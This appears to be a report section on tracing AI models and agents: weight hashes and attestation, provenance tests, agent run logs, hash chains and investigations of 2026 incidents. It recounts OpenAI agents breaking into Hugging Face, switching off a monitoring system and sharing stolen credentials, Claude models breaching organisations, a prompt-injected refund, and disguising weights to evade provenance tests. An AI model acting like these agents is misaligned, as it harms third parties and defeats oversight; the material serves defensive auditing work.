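The simplest substitute is a statement from the vendor, which would be more useful if it included a hash of the weights. A hash doesn't reveal the weights, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it. The customer cannot currently check whether the endpoint runs those weights, but it could see when the published hash changed. An investigator who later gained access to the vendor's servers could check the weights there against the hash.

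Hardware attestation can provide that check while the model is running. It usually works like this:

1. The customer sends the host a random number.
2. The processor hashes the software it has loaded into a protected area, and that software hashes the weights it loads.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a key built into the chip. The random number shows that the answer is not an old one.
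4. The customer checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.
5. The customer compares the hashes with the ones it expects, and sends prompts only over a connection that ends inside the protected area.

To check an attestation, the customer needs to know the expected hash of the weights. If the vendor published it in the system card, attestation could show that the endpoint runs exactly the weights the vendor tested. The customer would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone would have to inspect the loading software to confirm that it uses the weights it hashes.

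If the host offers no attestation, the customer can look for a change in the model's answers, as the previous section described. There are also statistical tests of whether one model descends from another.

### Tests that compare weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with different internal arrangements even if they learn similar skills. Fine-tuning changes these arrangements only slightly.

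The order of the units inside a new network is arbitrary, so shuffling it produces comparison copies that are just as plausible. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses these copies to calculate the probability that two independently trained models would match as closely as the pair being tested. If the real pair matches better than all of 999 shuffled copies, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 1,000. A related test that compares activity inside the models can trace individual parts, and it identified which parts of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B came from the larger Llama 3.1-8B.

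A newer method summarises a whole model in eight numbers. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, examine the part of each layer that controls how strongly signals pass through. They calculate its largest singular values, which measure how much it stretches signals in different directions. If qᵢ is each value's share of the total, the layer's score is

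f = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

The value f is roughly the number of directions that matter. It is 64 if 64 directions have equal shares and close to 1 if one direction dominates. The researchers divide the layers into eight groups from first to last and average f within each. They compare two models by the squared correlation between their eight averages. Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.0000 with its instruction-tuned version and 0.19 with the unrelated Mistral-7B.

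Some models, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, are siblings, meaning that they come from the same developer and a similar training process but neither is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that earlier tests often failed to distinguish siblings from unrelated models. Their test compares how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer. On more than 110 pairs, it separated unrelated models, siblings and models with a shared base much more clearly than the earlier tests did.

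Weight comparisons can miss distillation. He et al. found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.98 against another Qwen model. The score correctly places the model in the Qwen family but does not show that it was distilled from a DeepSeek model.

### Tests that compare answers

A tester without access to a model's weights has to rely on its answers. In 2025 this was much less reliable than testing with the weights, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), but a test from July 2026 has narrowed the gap. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) finds multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong confidently and consistently, and that an unrelated model seldom gets wrong in the same way. It then puts 40 of these questions to the suspect model and counts the matching answers. Two models that share many unusual mistakes are probably related.

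Building the question set requires the source model's internal probabilities for each answer. Anyone can get these for an open model such as Kimi K2.5 and so test whether a hosted product descends from it. For a closed GPT model, only OpenAI could build the set.

A model can have several ancestors. To find them, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, start with a pool of candidate models and check whether the one closest to the model being traced is closer than chance would explain. If so, they add it to the list of likely ancestors, remove it from the pool and repeat.

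| Test | What the tester needs | Result | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Both models' weights | Found 27 of 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of 90 unrelated ones | 25 models, mostly around 7 billion parameters |
| Stemma | The source's answer probabilities and the suspect's answers | Found 87.8% of related pairs with 1% false alarms; the best older method found 19.4% | 56 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters |
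| Qiu and colleagues | Answers from the suspect and all the candidates | Found both true ancestors among 50 candidates in 96% of cases | 455 models of up to 3 billion parameters |

All these models are far smaller than Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

In a large search, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false matches than true ones. Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 models for descendants of one base model, and 50 are descendants. At the rates in the table, Stemma would find about 44 of the 50 but would also flag about 100 unrelated models. The method of He and colleagues would find 45 and wrongly flag about 440. A positive result is therefore a reason to ask the vendor for records, not proof of descent. Stemma's ethics statement warns against using the method as the only basis for attribution.

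People may also try to hide a model's origin, which Stemma's developers did not test. A study by He and colleagues found that targeted changes to a model's weights lowered its similarity score with a related model from 1.00 to 0.65, but made its predictions about 12% worse by a standard measure. A gentler change made predictions only 3% worse and gave a score of 0.89, which would fall below a cut-off of 0.9 and so avoid detection. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports more success at detecting disguised models with another method. An attacker with full knowledge of the method trained a model to evade it, but the similarity stayed above the threshold on 200 test inputs that the model's owner had kept private.

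### A false match in Korea

A poor test can also lead to a false accusation. In January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that a competitor, Upstage, had derived its model Solar Open 100B from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. According to KoreaTechDesk, Ko found a 96.8% cosine similarity between the models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale signals inside the network. The claim was serious because Upstage was competing in a state programme that required companies to train their models from scratch.

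Cosine similarity is a bad measure for this purpose because LayerNorm parameters tend to be positive numbers of similar size, and any two lists of such numbers have a high cosine similarity. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 99%, but their correlation, which measures whether the numbers rise and fall together, is −0.5.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, called the match a statistical illusion. Digital Today reported that the day after the accusation, Kim presented the model's training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* describes the dispute as resolved. Upstage could respond this quickly because it had kept its training records, without which it would have had to argue about statistics.

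### The checkpoint OpenAI found late

OpenAI had to trace its own models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its two accounts of the shutdown give this sequence:

- **23 July 2026:** Staff reported that all work involving a family of internal research models had stopped, and that the weights were locked.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it.
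- **28 July:** In a public update, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted this model and restricted access to it.
- **29 July:** OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little traffic.

The public update referred to a single model, so it may have been accurate, but the report of 23 July covered the whole family and was wrong for six days. The first search may have missed the checkpoint because it had little traffic. Searching for activity finds busy models first, whereas a lineage record would list every checkpoint in the family and where each one runs, regardless of use.

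Searching the model family was complicated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company began training several research models in May and June. It also refers to "a training run that contributed to" the main one, which suggests there were others. OpenAI's public descriptions were also imprecise at first. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company initially mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model" and later called the same model an internal-only prototype.

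OpenAI needed a second search even though it owned the weights and controlled the research systems. A recall would be much harder for a developer whose customers have fine-tuned, compressed and copied its model. OpenAI has since moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies it could find from their original locations. It also plans to test the alignment of models used as teachers for distillation, because their faults could pass to student models that contain none of their weights.

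### Why keep records that cannot predict conduct

A signature shows where a model's weights came from and that nobody has altered them since they were signed, but not that the model behaves well. A signature from Anthropic on the weights of Mythos 5 would not have stopped the model from attacking the open-source project.

A model's component list doesn't predict how it will behave either. On 19 July another of OpenAI's internal models used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to the software store. This model came from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, but OpenAI describes it as distinct because its later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour, was different. The shared ancestry was a reason to examine Astra closely, but it couldn't show whether Astra would do the same. A buyer might reasonably ask why it should pay for records that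 can't be used to predict this.

Nobody can recall a faulty model, or compare its behaviour across companies, without knowing where it runs. Batch numbers on tins of food serve a similar purpose. They let a shop remove the affected batch when a tin makes someone ill, although they don't show whether the food is safe. Without them, the shop would have to throw away every tin or none.

Suppose three shops each notice an agent splitting a large refund into smaller ones to stay under the approval limit. Each shop has seen it once and would probably blame its own prompt. If their records show the same hash for the weights but different prompts and harnesses, the model becomes the most likely cause. The developer can then publish the hash so that other deployers, including companies it has never heard of, can search their records for it. If only shops using one fine-tuned version are affected,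 the rest can keep their agents running.

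## What an agent's log must record

The three shops could learn from their lineage records that they all run the same model, but they need the run logs to find out how each refund came to be split. Nian and colleagues describe a company in a similar position, whose agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. The company has to establish what happened, whether the agent followed the rules, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues think most companies running agents today could not answer these questions with confidence.

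### The fields and the questions they answer

| Field | What the harness stores | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run and agent identity | Run number, agent name, and the person or agent that started the run | Which entries belong together, and who set the task? |
| Model version | The dated name, and a hash of the weights if the deployer has one | Which model produced the output? |
| Configuration hash | One hash covering the prompt, harness, tools, limits and settings | Which rules were in force? |
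| Full context | Everything the model received, including web pages, memory and tickets | What had the model read, and who wrote it? |
| Tool calls | Name, arguments and result, including failed and blocked calls | What did the model request, and what came back? |
| Credential | An identifier for the key | On whose authority did the other system accept the request? |
| Approvals | Who decided, when, and what they saw | Did a person agree to this action? |
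| Outside effects | The receiving system's own reference number | Did the action take effect? |
| Recorded reasoning | Any text the model wrote before acting | What reason did the model give? |

Every entry also needs a timestamp. The configuration hash is useful only if the shop keeps the configuration it was computed from, because nobody can recover a prompt from its hash. The credential field should never contain the key itself, because anyone who reads the log could then use it to spend the shop's money. When one agent hands work to another, the identity field has to identify the run that made the request. Otherwise an investigator who knows which agent called the tool can't tell which agent set the task.

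The log must also record failed attempts. Suppose the company's agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, and a person then approved a reworded version. If the log contains only the final email, nobody can tell whether the agent was working around the check. Nian and colleagues found that existing tools rarely record retries, fallbacks and approvals as separate stages. If a log shows no approval, either none took place or the harness failed to record it. Logging the start and end of each stage may help, but Nian and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

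### A bad refund in six lines

Suppose a fraudster opens a ticket about a £140 coffee machine and hides a line in it that names a different card. The refund is above £100, so the harness holds it for approval. A good log of the run would look something like this:

| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:07 | Run 8841 starts for ticket 3307. Agent: refund-agent. Model: the vendor's dated name. Configuration: 5c1a…e08d |
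| 2 | 14:02:08 | Context sent to the model: prompt 31, two tool descriptions, full text of the ticket, including a hidden line naming the card ending 4402 |
| 3 | 14:02:11 | Tool call: read order 5519. Credential: orders-read. Result: coffee machine, £140, paid with the card ending 1178 |
| 4 | 14:02:15 | Reasoning: the customer has given a new card. Tool call: refund £140 to the card ending 4402. Held for approval |
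| 5 | 14:09:40 | Employee 12 approves. The screen showed the order number and the amount |
| 6 | 14:09:41 | Harness sends the refund. Credential: payments-2. Payment company accepts, reference P-70613 |

From these entries the shop can work out the fraud in a few minutes. The ticket supplied the wrong card, although the database had returned the right one, and the employee who approved the refund never saw the card number. Each missing field would leave a question open:

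| Missing field | What the shop can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Run number | Whether the order lookup and the refund belong to the same ticket, if the agent handles several at once |
| Model version | Whether other shops with similar refunds were running the same model |
| Configuration hash | Whether the £100 limit was in the harness that day or only in the prompt |
| Ticket text | Whether a customer planted the card number or the model invented it |
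| Result of the order lookup | Whether the database returned the wrong card |
| Arguments of the refund call | Whether the model requested the wrong card or the harness substituted it |
| Credential | Which key to withdraw, if staff and other agents also make refunds |
| Approval | Whether the employee agreed or the harness skipped the check |
| Payment reference | Whether the money moved, and which payment to dispute |
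| Recorded reasoning | What reason the model gave for using that card |

Losing the ticket text would do the most damage here, because it would hide the fraud. The reasoning is the least important record, since the ticket and the tool calls already explain where the card number came from. If the harness had stored only the employee's number in the approval entry, the shop might have disciplined that employee for approving a card number that the screen never displayed.

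Nian and colleagues measure these gaps by action coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and record fidelity, the share of required fields kept for each action. A log that listed both of the shop's tool calls but left out their arguments and results would have full action coverage but be almost useless for this investigation.

Checking a rule against a log can give three answers: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the question is undecidable. If the rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the question is provably undecidable, however long the log is. For example, "refunds above £100 need prior approval" depends on the amount, the approval and the times of both. Without approval entries, nobody could tell from the log whether a £140 refund followed the rule. A deployer should therefore list its rules and work out which fields each one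 needs before the agent's first run, because nobody can add missing fields afterwards.

### Ordinary logs and OpenTelemetry

An ordinary application log might record this refund in one line, with the time, the address of the payment service, a success code and how long the request took. For conventional software that is often enough, because a programmer can read the source code to work out why the program sent the request. But an agent's next step depends on the text in its prompt and partly on chance, so a programmer can't work out the reason for it just by reading the harness's source code.

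OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for how software reports its activity. It records a request as a trace, which is a series of timed steps called spans. In 2025, its conventions for generative AI had standard fields for the model requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens, the agent, the conversation and the tool. A deployer who uses them gets a good basic record of the run in a format that many monitoring products can read.

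However, the most useful content (prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results) was off by default, largely because it may contain personal data. The conventions also had no dedicated fields for a human approval, the credential behind a tool call or a hash of the whole configuration, although deployers can add their own. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A 1% sample is enough to find out why a website is slow, but it would miss the coffee-machine refund 99 times out of 100.

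### How a hash chain reveals changes

The employee who approved the refund, or the vendor of the harness, might later want to change the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. In Ojewale and colleagues' audit-trail software, the first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of an earlier hash. A checking program recalculates every hash in order and reports the position of the first mismatch.

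Suppose the stored hashes of entries 5 and 6 begin with 07e2 and 3f68. Someone edits entry 5 to record that the approval screen did show the card, and the edited entry's hash begins with d45b.

- If the editor leaves the stored hashes alone, entry 5 no longer matches 07e2.
- If the editor also replaces 07e2 with d45b, entry 5 passes but entry 6 fails, because its hash covered 07e2.
- If the editor recalculates both hashes, every entry passes. The last hash in the log now begins 81c0.
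- If the editor deletes entries 5 and 6, the four that remain also pass.

Recalculating the chain takes a computer a fraction of a second, so the chain alone offers little protection against someone who controls the whole log. The shop therefore needs to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the editor can't reach. A copy that reads "six entries, 3f68" exposes both the recalculated log and the shortened one. Ojewale and colleagues suggest sending hashes to an outside timestamping service or to a neutral organisation that several companies use. Anyone who controls the log can still rewrite entries added since the last copy was sent, so more frequent copies give better protection.

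Nian and colleagues rank logs by the strength of their tamper evidence. The weakest are logs that anyone with access can alter unnoticed. Append-only logs do not allow deletion or reordering, hash-chained logs link the entries, and signed logs also let an outsider check them without trusting the system that produced them. Almost none of the approaches they reviewed had any tamper evidence.

None of these methods can show that an entry was true when it was written. If a bug makes the harness record £140 but send £1,400, the chain will preserve the wrong amount. The shop can catch this by comparing its log with the payment company's statement each day. The comparison would also reveal any payment missing from the log, which would mean that the harness had failed to record it or that someone had used the credential without going through the harness.

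### Keeping the agent away from its own log

The harness should write the log, with permission only to add entries, not to change or delete them. The agent should have no credential for the log's storage. If the agent could write to the log, an investigator could not distinguish what it did from what it reported doing. The agent's own notes are worth keeping, but they should be treated as model output.

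Protecting the log from a coding agent is hard, because the agent often runs commands on the same computer as its harness and may be able to edit the harness's files. Sending each entry to another machine as soon as the harness writes it solves most of the problem. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its database, so a log stored there would have been lost in the same nine seconds.

These records matter even when the agent isn't trying to hide anything, which is often the case. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, it found that Claude never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions. But *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents switched off a system meant to watch them. A deployer can't know in advance which kind of run it will have to investigate.

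### How well the proposals have worked

Ojewale and colleagues tested their design by building an open-source library. It adds code to the training software that writes a log entry whenever fine-tuning starts, a test finishes or the software saves a checkpoint. Another piece of code records requests to the finished model. Managers use a command-line tool to enter the reason, scope and conditions of each approval or waiver in the same log. In the case of the bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage, investigators could use this log to look up the version, prompt and approvals in force that day. They would still have to interview staff and analyse the conversation to find out why the advice was bad.

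This demonstration shows that the parts fit together, but it was not a trial in a working bank. Nian and colleagues also point out that its list of events follows a model from training to deployment and does not cover an agent's tool calls, retries or handovers to other agents. A deployer needs to log both. For example, the shop's configuration hash connects a run to the manager who approved that configuration.

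Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry in every case. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was under 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, and Aegis would add only about 2.5 seconds to a run with 300 tool calls, so the delay is a poor reason not to keep a proper log.

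The evidence that Aegis prevents harm is weaker. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, blocking them all would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%. Aegis records the agent that made a call more reliably than the chain of people and agents that led to it.

### When no log survives

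An agent's output often gets separated from the records of how it was produced. Someone pastes the answer into a report, or a ticketing system strips out the technical details, and no company in the chain has a record of the whole run. Nian and colleagues developed and tested implicit execution tracing, a method for recovering part of that history from the text alone.

The method uses a secret key to nudge each agent's choice of words, too slightly for a reader to notice, so that each agent's text carries a different statistical pattern. An auditor with the key slides a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against every agent's pattern, and looks for where the best match changes. In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution fell to between 21%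 and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods tested.

So the method can recover some information, but not much in the hardest case. Someone who controls how the model picks its tokens must also add the pattern in advance, so a shop that rents a closed model would depend on the vendor for that. Because the pattern is in the text, it could indicate which agent wrote a message to the fraudster, but not who approved the refund or which credential was used to pay it. Nian and colleagues accept that the method can't check whether an agent followed a rule or repair an altered log, and they don't offer it as a substitute for keeping a log.

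### Finding incidents in the logs

Anthropic had logs of all four of its incidents and still took months to find them. Its July search covered about 141,000 transcripts of runs that staff believed might have had internet access. Anthropic used an AI agent to find these transcripts, but the agent missed a batch from other runs that had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

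Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. That left 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, for Claude to review. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 working years to read them. Anthropic found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

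Finding all four again is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the search, because a search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The first stage could also have missed incidents that showed none of the signs on its list.

July's failure came from the choice of transcripts, before anyone had assessed their contents. Every prompt stated that there was no internet access, so nobody could have found the affected runs by searching the declared settings. If the log had recorded each run's connections, a simple query would have found them. For fields like this one, the harness should record what it observes as well as what the configuration specifies.

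SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that 87% of the model's recorded reasoning in the January run described the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, while 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else. Once Anthropic had found the transcripts, it could calculate these figures seven months after the run only because it had kept the full text.

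OpenAI's search is larger and slower. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that the company is going back month by month through about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of logs. It uses about 7,000 graphics processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, which would come to more than $45 million over three months. After a broad search, AI systems narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators review each remaining case. A month into the search, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in but expected more cases.

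OpenAI went back through earlier runs partly because it had changed what it was looking for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of models using improper strategies to solve hard tasks. The wider search covers behaviour a security team would not have looked for, such as agents posting messages on other people's websites. OpenAI could not have done this search if it had kept only its old security alerts and deleted the runs.

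A log helps only if its owner is willing to search it. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) report in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that outside researchers uncovered many of the incidents, some of which OpenAI had missed for months. OpenAI said in late September that its review would take months to complete. Reuters had also reported that company lawyers discouraged investigators from looking beyond the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI denies.

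Delay also affects the organisations whose systems an agent accesses. OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, and the review found the activity in mid-August. OpenAI notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials had heard nothing for almost three months (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

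A small deployer has far less to search, but it can make the same mistake of waiting until someone complains. The shop could check every night for refunds to a card that didn't pay for the order. This takes one line of database code if the log records both card numbers.

### Storage

A careless design can make logs much larger than they need to be, because the prompt grows at every step. If each step adds c kilobytes, saving every prompt in full over n steps takes

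c × n(n + 1) / 2

kilobytes, whereas saving only the additions takes c × n. For 200 steps of 5 kilobytes each, that is about 100 megabytes against one. The harness can store each piece of text once and list the order in which the model received the pieces. It has to make a new entry whenever it replaces old history with a summary, because the model then no longer sees the original text.

At one megabyte a run, 50,000 runs a day add up to about 18 terabytes a year. Ordinary cloud storage costs roughly two cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping a year of logs would cost around $400 a month. Searching them with an AI model would cost far more, judging by OpenAI's bill, and so would paying staff to read the results.

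### Personal data

Privacy is a more serious objection. A complete log of the shop's agent contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and a thief who copied the log would get them all. It may also contain material that the agent should never have had.

An agent's log can duplicate the user data that the agent leaked. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's research environment posted 53 images to image-hosting sites, at unlisted addresses. Users had put the images into ChatGPT without opting out of having their data used for training. OpenAI strips names, contact details and metadata from such data before training, but it would not say whether the images showed real people. It has had most of them taken down. A complete log of those runs would help OpenAI trace the leak, but it would also contain the images.

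Ojewale and colleagues recommend splitting the log. The main trail holds hashes, redacted summaries and pointers to a fuller log that fewer people may open. They also recommend recording each time someone views the evidence. Splitting the log also makes it possible to delete customer data without breaking a hash chain. Removing a customer's name from a chained entry would break the chain, but the shop can safely delete a ticket if the entry contains only the ticket's hash.

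After deleting the text, the shop could still confirm that a copy of the ticket from elsewhere matched the one the model read, but it could no longer search old tickets for the same hidden line.

A hash doesn't always hide the data it was made from. Someone who knows a card's issuer and last four digits has at most a million card numbers left to try, and can hash them all in about a second to find the match. The harness should therefore add a long random number to each piece of personal data before hashing it, store that number with the full text, and delete both together.

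Deleting everything quickly would protect customers best, but Anthropic's fourth incident was discovered seven months after the run. Nobody would have found it if the company had deleted its transcripts after 30 days. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for some months, and the tool calls, approvals and hashes for longer. Shops that handle medical or financial complaints may want to keep the text for less time, but they will then be unable to investigate some incidents that are discovered late.

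### Secrets, zero retention and logs held by the vendor

Companies also worry about exposing their prompts, training data and methods. For cases where they won't share a log, Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers. A vendor signs a statement that gives a log entry's location and number, the model version and a few hashes, but not the entry's contents. If there is a dispute, an auditor with permission to see the entry can check that it is the one the vendor signed for. Companies can thus link their records without publishing them, though an auditor without that permission learns very little.

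Some customers have a zero-retention contract, under which the vendor keeps no prompts or outputs after answering. This protects the customer's data from a breach at the vendor. The customer can still keep its own log, but that log will be the only one, so a customer that relies on the vendor for evidence will have none. The vendor could still return a signed hash of each exchange without keeping a copy, which would let the customer prove that it hadn't altered its own.

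Many agent products instead run on the vendor's servers and give customers only a summary of each run. After a bad refund, the shop might have to ask the harness vendor for evidence of the vendor's own bug. Before buying, the shop can ask for a full export in a format it can read and a daily copy of the latest hash. The hash alone would prevent the vendor from rewriting earlier entries unnoticed. If the vendor withholds the model's full reasoning, as some do, the shop should record that the reasoning field contains a summary.

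Using only its own logs, Hugging Face reconstructed thousands of its intruder's actions. It did not know which model was behind them until OpenAI came forward, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Recording an action before it happens

Logs can help stop incidents that continue or recur, as many do. The fraudster who got £140 from the shop will probably try again, and the shop can stop the next attempt only if it knows that the card number came from the ticket. Logs come too late to prevent harm that takes nine seconds and happens once. A perfect log would not have saved PocketOS's database, and a company with little money might do better to spend it on narrower credentials against such harm.

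A harness that checks a refund against the £100 limit already has the amount, the card and the credential, so it can record them with little extra work. It should write the entry before it sends the request and add the result afterwards. If the harness crashes in between, the shop will find an entry with no result and know to ask the payment company whether the money moved.

The shop can also have the harness refuse any refund it fails to log, so that an agent can't move money through the harness without leaving a record. A full disk or a lost connection to the log would then stop all refunds. During such a fault, the shop might hold only the refunds and let the agent keep answering questions.

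## Identifying whose agent acted

The shop can trace a bad refund because it holds its own agent's log. An organisation harmed by someone else's agent has to start from its own records, usually a network address, an account and a list of requests. These seldom identify the model or the company running it, because an agent's requests look much like any other program's.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It could tell which credentials the intruder had touched, and that an AI agent had run the attack from start to finish, apparently in a harness built for security research. But it could not identify the model, or even tell whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. OpenAI came forward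 five days after the announcement.

### Clues that pointed to other people

Part of the trail led to Modal, a cloud computing company. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face edited its account on 29 July to clarify that nobody had broken into Modal itself. One of Modal's customers had left an application open to the internet, and the agents had used it as a base.

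The application was called CyberGym, which is also the name of a public cybersecurity benchmark. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a further correction on 30 July, according to which an unknown third party had set up and named the application. The maintainers of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were attempting, were not involved.

The accounts were also misleading. OpenAI later found that its agents had obtained 14 working Hugging Face tokens from a public dataset. Anything an agent did with one of these tokens would look like the work of the token's owner.

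Hugging Face's later timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions that the company recovered from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The company was lucky to have these logs, because a more careful intruder would have left fewer records. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

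Other victims never notice the intrusion. When Anthropic found from its own transcripts that its models had broken into three organisations, it could at first reach only two, and neither had detected the break-in.

### Early signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave several times before Hugging Face announced anything:

- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through an internal software store that was supposed to supply them only with software packages. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the store as a message board, and saw agents going online when they weren't allowed to.
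- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** The store had crashed the night before under the agents' activity. Responders found an unauthorised user account and signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and set up a new one.

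Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents had internet access again the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI had records, and in June its staff traced the alert to the right test. But the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand why the message board mattered, so they treated the July compromise as a fault in one piece of software. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

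### How the two investigations met

OpenAI's agents finished their attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on 19 July, about unusual activity by accounts connected with the software store. Staff linked this to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs that day. They still had no reason to connect the activity with Hugging Face.

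On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account on a third company's service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

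Hugging Face then supplied two more matches from its investigation: the hostname of OpenAI's software store and the same account on the third company's service.

The three clues differ in strength. The same long random credential will not turn up in two investigations by coincidence, but two intruders could both find one left in public, so OpenAI says that the matching credentials made a shared incident "possible". The storage account was stronger evidence because both companies had seen the intruder using it. Only the hostname pointed to an operator, but an outsider may not recognise the name of an internal machine. None of the three clues identified a model, so OpenAI had to identify it from its own records.

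OpenAI published its findings on 21 July and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate for the activity on its own network, but OpenAI had to compare evidence with Hugging Face to learn that its agents had attacked the company.

### Dividing the actions between two models

In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of models, "including" GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it did not name. A week later, outsiders still could not tell whether other models were involved. Forlini quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company had mentioned two models but had referred to "a combination of different models".

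OpenAI's technical report in August put the number at two. The main one was an internal research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The report divides the actions roughly as follows:

| | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Carried out the main chain of attack, from the first production server to private data, source code, the company's private network and its messaging system | Created a repository with an exposed credential, ran code on another production server, and read small amounts of protected data |
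| Other companies | Took over the Modal customer's application and used the third-party storage account | Added a label to a repository in the storage account |
| Message board | Took part | Took part |

A fair account of the incident needs more than the model's name. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, but the attacking agents ran it without the product's safeguards, and OpenAI's harness experiment suggests that the product would have behaved very differently. A customer who heard only that "GPT-5.6 Sol hacked Hugging Face" would learn little about the agent it was renting.

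Shared credentials made it harder to tell which agent had taken an action. OpenAI had listed insufficient attribution of models' network actions as a risk its controls were meant to address. Yet many of its research runs used the same credential to log in to the software store, so the credential in an access record did not identify the run that had sent a request. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs after the July crash. The agents then found a way to post messages without logging in, which made the sender even harder to identify.

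Agents also passed stolen credentials to each other. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent read protected data at Hugging Face with a credential it had found on the message board. A search for the run that stole the credential would have led to the wrong agent. OpenAI does not estimate how much work this added, but investigators had to match requests to full run transcripts, which are far longer than access logs.

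### What METR and Redwood Research established

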